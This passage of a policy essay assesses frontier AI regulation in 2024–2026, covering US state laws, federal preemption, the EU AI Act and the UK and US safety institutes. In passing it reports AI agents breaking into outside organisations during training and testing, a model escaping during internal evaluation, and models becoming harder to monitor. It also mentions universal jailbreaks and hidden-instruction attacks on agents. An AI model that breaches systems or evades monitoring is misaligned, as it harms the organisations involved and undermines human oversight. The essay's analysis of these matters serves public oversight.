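Illinois lawmakers, including members of Trump's own party, passed SB 315 almost unanimously despite a warning from the president to the states, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the reporter that Illinois was "pretty independent".

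In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also establish CAISI in statute, making it harder for a later president to close. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption language could apply to all three state frontier laws.

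House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That judgment seems right, because three years of preemption would be a long time if the federal rules did not work, and states could not make up for their failures in the meantime.

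In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, followed with another framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry but had to override state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. By then members had introduced dozens of AI bills. The name of one, the American AI Security Act, shows how far security had replaced safety as the selling point.

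Congress passed none of these frontier bills before the November elections. In late September, the only AI measure that seemed likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The Senate returned on November 9 for a five-week session, but by early December Congress had still not enacted a federal standard. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

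Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. House Democrats' reaction in June suggests they will ask for more in exchange for preempting state laws, or for less preemption. Trump can still veto any bill they pass.

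### Did the failed bill help or hinder the later ones?

On the day of the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a statement released by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 had "inspired a national movement". On supporters' hopeful account, the bill served as a first draft for later laws and made milder ones look reasonable. If so, we would expect the later laws to reuse features that came from SB 1047 in particular, and some of the bill's opponents to accept those laws.

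On the gloomier account, the industry learned to organise by fighting SB 1047, and its opposition weakened every law that followed. If so, no later state law would include any of the provisions that companies fought in 2024, even where legislators tried to restore them.

The resemblance between the texts is weaker evidence for the hopeful account than it looks. All three texts use the 10^26 threshold, which came from Biden's order. They also require published safety frameworks, which leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before California's legislature voted on the final bill. CSIS attributes the similarity to many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups working on American and European rules at once. Even without SB 1047, some state would probably have tried to turn the companies' promises into law.

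Other evidence does suggest that SB 53 drew on SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's instructions on how to inform employees of their rights and its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, neither of which came from the Seoul promises. The veto of SB 1047 also led directly to the expert report that shaped SB 53. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and his promise to act would have made a second veto harder to explain.

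The best evidence for the gloomier account comes from 2025. California's legislators put audits into SB 53 and then took them out, and New York's gave up audits and a release ban they had originally wanted. The account predicts losses like these, but companies would have opposed compulsory audits even without SB 1047, so the cuts do not show that the earlier fight strengthened the opposition. CSIS suggests another cause, a "lock-in effect" from SB 53. Once California had enacted a mild law, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills towards it. In New York, the passage of SB 53 may have lowered ambitions more than the failure of SB 1047 did.

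Not every later law suffered. Illinois legislators enacted the audits that California and New York had given up, with votes from both parties. Technology companies lobbied hard against the audits, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Its willingness to tolerate an idea from that defeated bill counts against calling the idea premature.

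*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers were trying to create a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A large company may prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones, and audits to lawsuits, so OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind about regulation. According to the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions, legislators also added a statement during the negotiations that SB 315 creates no civil liability. The companies were not willing to accept such liability, which could have cost them more than any other provision.

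Legislators announced the Illinois bill five weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, when the danger was much easier to explain than in 2024. The vote may therefore reflect alarm about that model and reveal little about the long-term effect of SB 1047. This weakens the hopeful account, but it weakens the gloomier one more, because that account implies that the opposition built in 2024 should still have been strong enough to defeat the bill.

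Congress would probably have fought over federal preemption without SB 1047, so that fight is probably not the opposition's main legacy. Legislators in 42 states introduced 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI in 2025, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count, and most had nothing to do with frontier models. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* complained of several separate patchworks, including one on algorithmic pricing. The frontier laws have so far survived the preemption fight. Industry spending on elections may be a more important legacy, because it can change who writes the next law.

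The hopeful account fits the state laws better, though its supporters go too far when they credit the bill with every feature the laws share with it. How much harm the failure did also depends on what Wiener could have passed instead. Given what Newsom accepted in his veto message, he might well have signed a transparency law in 2024, a year before California got one. The delay probably did little harm, because that year came before the first persuasive evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The release ban and the power to sue for damages are more serious losses, since no state has brought them back, even after Mythos.

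## The European Union as the case that legislated early

The European Union was the only large Western jurisdiction to pass a statute on the most capable AI models in the first wave of regulation. Its duties for these models had already applied for five months when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A premature law should by now fit the technology badly, have fallen behind schedule and have lost political support, whereas a law worth passing early should have had its duties in force when dangerous capabilities arrived.

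### A late addition to a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The draft banned a few practices and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control. General-purpose models fitted this scheme poorly because they have no single use. In 2023 legislators "scrambled", as CSIS put it, to add rules for them. France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise made developers' duties binding but left most of the detail to a code of practice.

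The Act puts basic documentation and copyright duties on nearly all developers of general-purpose models. It adds a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 gives developers in this tier four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause;
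- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but without licensing. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw it afterwards.

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its safety chapter applies only to the systemic-risk tier. A developer that signs must write a safety framework and, before releasing each model, send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. The developer must always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has five days to report a serious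 cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also requires outside evaluation, which the Act does not, as CSIS notes. There are exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the legal duties and show compliance some other way.

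The public can see little of this compliance because developers send their full reports to the AI Office. The Code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it was relying on alerts from a panel of scientists, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The panel can send a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk from a model, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send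 alerts for ten of the twelve months.

| Date | Model rules in the EU | Events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties begin | |
| April 2026 | Duties apply, no power to enforce | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| May and June 2026 | Duties apply, no power to enforce | Most of the incidents OpenAI later listed |
| July 2026 | Duties apply, no power to enforce | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
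| August 2026 | Commission can enforce | AI Office sends its first formal requests |

So Europe had duties in force when a model with dangerous hacking ability appeared, as supporters of early law would have hoped, but it is harder to show that the duties mattered. Anthropic had signed the Code and restricted Mythos Preview, but it had promised that sort of caution in its own policy since 2023. A less careful developer would have known that the Commission could not fine it until August.

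The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict the model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### Questions, but no penalties

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative". The office now expected developers to have their paperwork ready, and it asked those in the systemic-risk tier extra questions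 about Article 55. It had also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

The Commission became blunter as more incidents came to light. On September 11 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents from both companies had broken into outside organisations. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests covered, among other things, whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

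In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes, the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

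Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court, so the lack of a penalty proves little yet. The shortage of staff is a better reason for doubt, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rested on what developers declared about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Analysts have overestimated Claude's training compute, which supports the case for checking claims about computing power.

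The reporting duty has a mixed record. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

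### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act generally exempts testing that developers do before releasing a model. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so it fell into what the New York Times called a murky area, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing. Virkkunen disagrees and said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

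Virkkunen can argue that a company that sells a model in Europe must also answer for how it trained and tested the model. Under the Code, developers should manage systemic risk over a model's whole life, which begins, under the Commission's guidelines, at the start of the main training run. The lawyers can reply that neither a code nor guidelines can override an exemption in the Act itself. No court has decided the question, and the Commission can make inquiries for a while without prompting a ruling. But a fine for an escape during testing would almost certainly bring the exemption before a court.

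If the lawyers are right, Europe's early law did not cover the first serious loss-of-control incidents because it followed the model of product safety law, in which a maker's duties begin when a product reaches the market. The white paper of July 2023 had already argued that rules should cover development, so European legislators did not need two more years to learn this. Still, a later drafter might well have done better, since SB 53, which California wrote two years later, requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use. The exemption for systems not yet on the market seems to be mostly inherited from the 2021 draft, which makes it more a fault of aim than of timing.

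### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU's clearest retreat came in the summer of 2026, when it postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. In September 2025 Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, still wanted to keep the original timetable, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed the delay in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have started. They now begin on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and the bodies that would certify products were not ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

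The Omnibus did not postpone or weaken the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more to supervise. The office now has exclusive authority over AI products that a company builds on its own model and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). When supervising these systems, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

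This result is awkward for critics of the pivot such as Howard, who wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications and leave models alone. Europe's rules for applications were not ready five years after the Commission proposed them, while its rules for models, which legislators added in a hurry in 2023, started on time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the critics, though. Rules for uses affect far more companies and depend on 27 national governments. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of those governments had told the Commission about their contact point for market surveillance. The systemic-risk tier affects a handful of mostly American developers, and one office in Brussels enforces it. Few European companies had much reason to fight this tier, so its survival is weak evidence that it is well designed.

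In December 2024 Leicht predicted political trouble, writing that the Act had used up a lot of goodwill and was very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. The postponement fits that account, though Europe has so far retreated only on its rules for uses of AI, not on those for models. After the summer of 2026 the loudest complaints about the model rules came from people who wanted Europe to do more. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of frontier models, in the words of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She and her commissioners had still not decided whether to propose stricter rules, because other countries might not follow.

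### How much of the law can change

Leicht's other criticism, from *A Moving Target*, is that the Act's drafters kept writing rules for technical approaches that developers soon moved on from. Leicht argued that by mid-2025, inference scaling and frequent, incremental model releases had made the compute threshold and the pre-release duties "onerous and confusing", and that the Code of Practice had to fix the resulting problems.

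Supporters can answer that the Code was built to do that. Legislators put general duties in the statute, such as assessing and reducing risk, and left the methods to the Code, which the AI Office can have revised without a new law, probably about every two years. The Code already deals with frequent releases by letting a developer do less for a model that it can show is as safe as one it has already assessed. If a new kind of test replaces today's, a revised Code can require it.

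This is a good answer about methods. Two years is still slow when tests go out of date within months, but it is much better than writing them into a statute. The answer doesn't work for scope, because the worst misfit, the exemption for testing, is also the hardest part to revise. Only legislators can change it, whereas the Commission can move the compute threshold by itself.

Even that part is easier to change than opponents of early law tend to assume. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, while the British Parliament took three decades to drop the red flag requirement. But negotiators settled the Omnibus text in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it does not address the exemption. In the worked example, the value of acting early depended on the chance of correcting a bad rule in time. Europe has shown that it can amend the Act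 quickly when industry wants relief, but it has not yet done so to close a gap in the model rules.

### Reach beyond Europe

Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI and Anthropic must comply to sell their models in Europe. A developer could withhold a model from Europe or release it there later, but the safety work in Article 55 concerns the model itself, so it would make little sense to evaluate a model only for European customers.

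It is much less clear that the Act changed what American developers do. They had already promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and California's SB 53 resembles the Code but drew on SB 1047. The Code may have made some existing practices harder to drop, since a signatory that abandoned its framework would now have to explain the decision to a regulator.

OpenAI's conduct in Australia suggests that companies do not automatically follow European practices elsewhere. After noticing the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the government, far longer than the Code's five days. Australia had no comparable rule.

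The Commission also seems to doubt that its own law is enough. It drew up an action plan on AI and cybersecurity because advanced AI can produce in minutes or hours the kind of attack tool that may sell for over €1 million on the grey market, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. It has also sought an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but has not yet won over President Trump. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has improved the chances of an agreement.

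## Whether the safety institutes built lasting expertise

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers when the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people. Britain and the United States instead started by hiring experts. In 2023 they set up institutes to test frontier models, but gave them no power over developers. Defenders of the pivot often cite these institutes as its best result, partly because both have outlasted the governments that founded them. But survival is a weak test of their value, and they faced a harder one in 2026, when a dangerous model existed and they had to show they could do something useful.

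### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department. It studies what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. It has no founding statute, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament.

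By 2025 AISI reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI's first three years highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, though that count comes from the department that runs AISI. They also note that AISI has recruited top technical people despite paying less than companies do.

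AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, a free software framework for testing models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. AISI has also published research that officials could not easily get elsewhere. For example, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone deciding how long to restrict a model needs an estimate of this gap, because it is roughly how long the restriction will keep the ability out of general circulation.

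Britain's institute survived a change of governing party and then a change of prime minister. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules on the few companies building the most powerful models. It kept the institute but has not passed the rules. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, took "safety" out of the name, he also dropped part of the remit, saying AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Most of its work on severe risks continued, including work on loss of control, and five months later AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

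### America's institute

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Like Britain's AISI, the institute has no statute of its own. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, far less than AISI received.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, weeks after President Trump took office. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to develop voluntary standards, evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks, and help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Its best-known publication that year was an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on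 average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This was useful security research, and it also suited an administration that saw AI as a race with China.

After Mythos, while the White House was considering a formal review of new models, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

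By late October 2026 the administration had renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. Three names in three years suggest that each set of officials wanted to present the body as its own, but they would probably not have renamed it if they had meant to abolish it.

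| Year | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce; AI Safety Institute from November | Commerce announces it in November |
| 2024 | Labour takes office and keeps it | $10 million from Congress; agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2025 | New name; about £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Director leaves; first new name; DeepSeek evaluation |
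| 2026 | Tests Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra; £120 million more promised | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; second new name |

One CAISI project shows both its continuity and its pace. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, and the government asked for work on chemistry. The first result, DualChem, came out 20 months later. It has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm, and Scale kept them private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more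 likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Twenty months is a long time for one test. AISI built its Zero Energy simulation in five.

### How a test before release works

A pre-deployment evaluation begins with a voluntary agreement. The developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model, usually through the developer's servers and for a limited time. The developer may also supply a version without safeguards, so the testers can see what the model could do if a user bypassed the safeguards.

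The testers then ask the model expert-level questions about biology and chemistry, have it attack simulated computer networks, and give it longer tasks to carry out as an agent. They also look for wording that gets past the safeguards and makes the model answer requests it should refuse. They send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix the problems, delay the release or go ahead. Neither institute can block a release, and the results may not be published.

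In 2024, the two institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published the results about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

Testing by the institutes can still lead a company to change its product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

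AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Finding these jailbreaks was getting harder. Of two models released six months apart, the later one took AISI's experts about 40 times as long to break. The tests probably helped developers improve their safeguards, but developers also released models whose safeguards government experts had already broken. This is consistent with a system in which testers advise companies on safeguards but don't control what they release.

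### What the institutes could do about Mythos

AISI could test Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it because its simulated networks already existed. Without those results, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on Anthropic and its partners to know how dangerous the model was. The tests also showed what the model could not yet do, which a company advertising its own caution has less reason to emphasize.

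A new body could not have produced this in a few weeks, because the work required people who understood both hacking and language models, earlier results to compare with, and developers who trusted the body with unreleased models. This is the best evidence that the money spent since 2023 built a lasting capability.

But Anthropic, not AISI, decided what happened to Mythos Preview, and it would almost certainly have restricted the model without AISI. The institute's influence is easier to see inside the British government. The NCSC published its advice on the day AISI released the Zero Energy results, so the people who defend hospitals and power stations had an official interpretation of the test as soon as it was public.

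CAISI had the expertise to contribute too, but others made the decisions. In June 2026 its parent department restricted Fable 5, although Anthropic says CAISI's researchers rated the model's safeguards highly. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary testing, gave the National Security Agency the decisive role. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

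CAISI may have had more influence than this suggests. Its view of the safeguards could have helped persuade Commerce to lift the restrictions after 18 days, and officials would have no reason to publicise that. Still, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that defence research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory independently check the NSA's judgment, partly because they have secure facilities and do not rely on money from developers. CAISI was not the obvious candidate, despite being a government testing body with three years' experience.

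### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

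The administration dropped the request 17 days after it became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) adds that on October 9 President Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models in December, so the interruption did little visible damage. But it showed that AISI could lose its access even when it had done nothing wrong and had no dispute with any developer.

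The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include the lack of legal powers to access models, independently verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". AISI's jailbreak results suggest that such differences could realistically arise.

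A British law would have helped less in September than the committee's list implies. The developers are American, so Britain could have enforced a duty to share models only by keeping those models off the British market. A company facing incompatible requests from London and Washington might have delayed its model's British release. A law would be more useful against a developer that chose not to cooperate, because AISI has no way to deal with one under its current arrangements.

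Critics of voluntary testing argue that it can even do harm, because a company can mention a government test in its publicity and the public may take that as approval. This argument has some merit, because a test that finds serious weaknesses looks much the same from outside as one that finds none if nobody publishes the details. Testing bodies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they need. The Treasury's plan adds to this problem in a related field, because a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity will rely on up to £200 million of model credits, mostly from companies whose models AISI tests.

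AISI's published record is some defence against the charge that it goes easy on developers, because it includes results that embarrassed them, such as the universal jailbreaks. The narrowness of its tests is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing. A check of a nearly finished model days before its release comes too late to catch that, and it doesn't cover the developer's controls on training and internal use. The committee lists those controls as a separate gap, which greater skill at pre-deployment testing would not fill.

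### The network, the report and the company frameworks

Ten countries and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help. The members have run joint tests and compared methods. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. It evidently could not stop one of its leading members from asking companies to withhold models from another.

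The *International AI Safety Report*, which also came out of the Bletchley summit, has its secretariat at AISI. It has had two full editions, an interim version in May 2024 and two shorter updates. The report has no authority, but it gives officials in small countries, which could never hire a hundred specialists, a regular evidence summary that no company wrote. Other governments' reports have used its phrase "evidence dilemma", which suggests that people drafting policy read the report.

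The companies' promises are easier to measure. At Seoul, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for severe risks, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Few companies had said how much risk they would accept or what would make them pause development.

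Low marks against nuclear power's standards are unsurprising, since the nuclear industry had decades to develop its methods. It is more telling that, in the same study, a company that copied the best practice already present in the other frameworks would have scored 52%, which means the companies could do considerably better without inventing anything.

Grading documents also doesn't show whether companies do what they promise. Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure that for the earlier commitments companies made at the White House in 2023, scoring 16 companies on publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was only about half the available marks. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have good security that they don't disclose, so the scores are better evidence about disclosure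 than about safety, though outsiders still have little reason to be confident in promises they can't check.

The expertise people gained by working on AI inside government may last longer than any of these documents. Jade Leung co-wrote the July 2023 white paper, then became AISI's chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stepped back from both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and stayed on as vice-chair. Her career directly links the pivot's proposals to the institution that followed, and it shows how much a young body can depend on a few people.

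Claims about the wider workforce deserve caution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link AISI and the Bletchley summit to an industry of 12,500 jobs checking AI systems. The government published that figure in November 2024, when AISI was a year old, so much of the industry must have existed before it.

### Would institutions alone have been enough?

In December 2024 Leicht argued that advocates should have used the years after ChatGPT mainly to build, fund and legally protect institutions. On this view, the safety institutes gained expertise that people of many political outlooks respected, and they provoked almost none of the opposition that binding rules did. They could also build credibility as established government bodies, so that legislators would take their recommendations seriously when the danger became concrete and another chance to legislate came. The push for rules had put that credibility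 at risk, above all in the United States, where the institute was tied to a contested executive order.

Leicht said the argument works only if danger grows fairly smoothly, with visible warnings before a disaster. That condition has held so far. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents alarmed governments without causing a catastrophe, and the institutes had been running for more than two years by then.

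It is less clear that the institutes could have been created without the rest of the pivot. The British case supports Leicht best, because Britain probably did not need a licensing proposal to found a testing body. The government announced its taskforce before Altman asked the Senate for licences and before the white paper appeared, and presented it as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. Whittlestone, another co-author of the white paper, argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that the ability to monitor AI can appeal to governments that care mainly about innovation or national security, which fits the British case.

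Building this expertise probably did require the alarm about AI. Britain's taskforce came five months after ChatGPT and a month after the open letter calling for a pause. A body ministers created only to encourage adoption would have had little reason to spend its money on simulated cyberattacks. The American institute was part of a programme that also included compulsory reporting, and it is hard to say whether the Commerce Department would have set it up without the rest of that programme.

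The institutes also needed developers to give them access, and the push for rules may have helped. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agreements with the US institute on August 29, 2024, as California's legislature was completing its votes on SB 1047. Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement and called it "important that this happens at the national level". The next three companies signed while the White House was considering formal review. Both times, companies could use voluntary testing to show that they didn't need compulsion. The timing doesn't prove that pressure for rules led to the agreements, and the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements survived 2025, when Washington wasn't threatening to regulate frontier models. But a campaign for institutions alone would have had to win access without that pressure.

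Leicht was right about the danger to the US institute but seems to have overestimated it. The institute survived the end of Biden's order, with a new name, a new director and a narrower remit. By 2026 it had agreements with five developers, up from two. Any lasting harm from its link to the order may have been to its standing, which could explain why the White House turned to the NSA.

The prediction about credibility has proved half right. In Britain, a committee with members from three parties used AISI's reputation to argue for giving the institute powers it lacks, but the government has so far offered money instead. In Washington, CAISI had expertise and broad acceptance among companies, but it was not put in charge of the decisions it was best equipped to inform.

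The politically easier strategy of building institutions also had one fairly direct test. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established the US institute in law without requiring licences or imposing duties on developers. More than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to make the institute permanent before the end of the year. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it. Leicht could reply that the fights over Biden's order and SB 1047 had made even this contentious. But if Congress would not protect a small testing body that the industry itself wanted, building institutions was politically harder than the argument assumes.

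## The political backlash and whether credibility was spent

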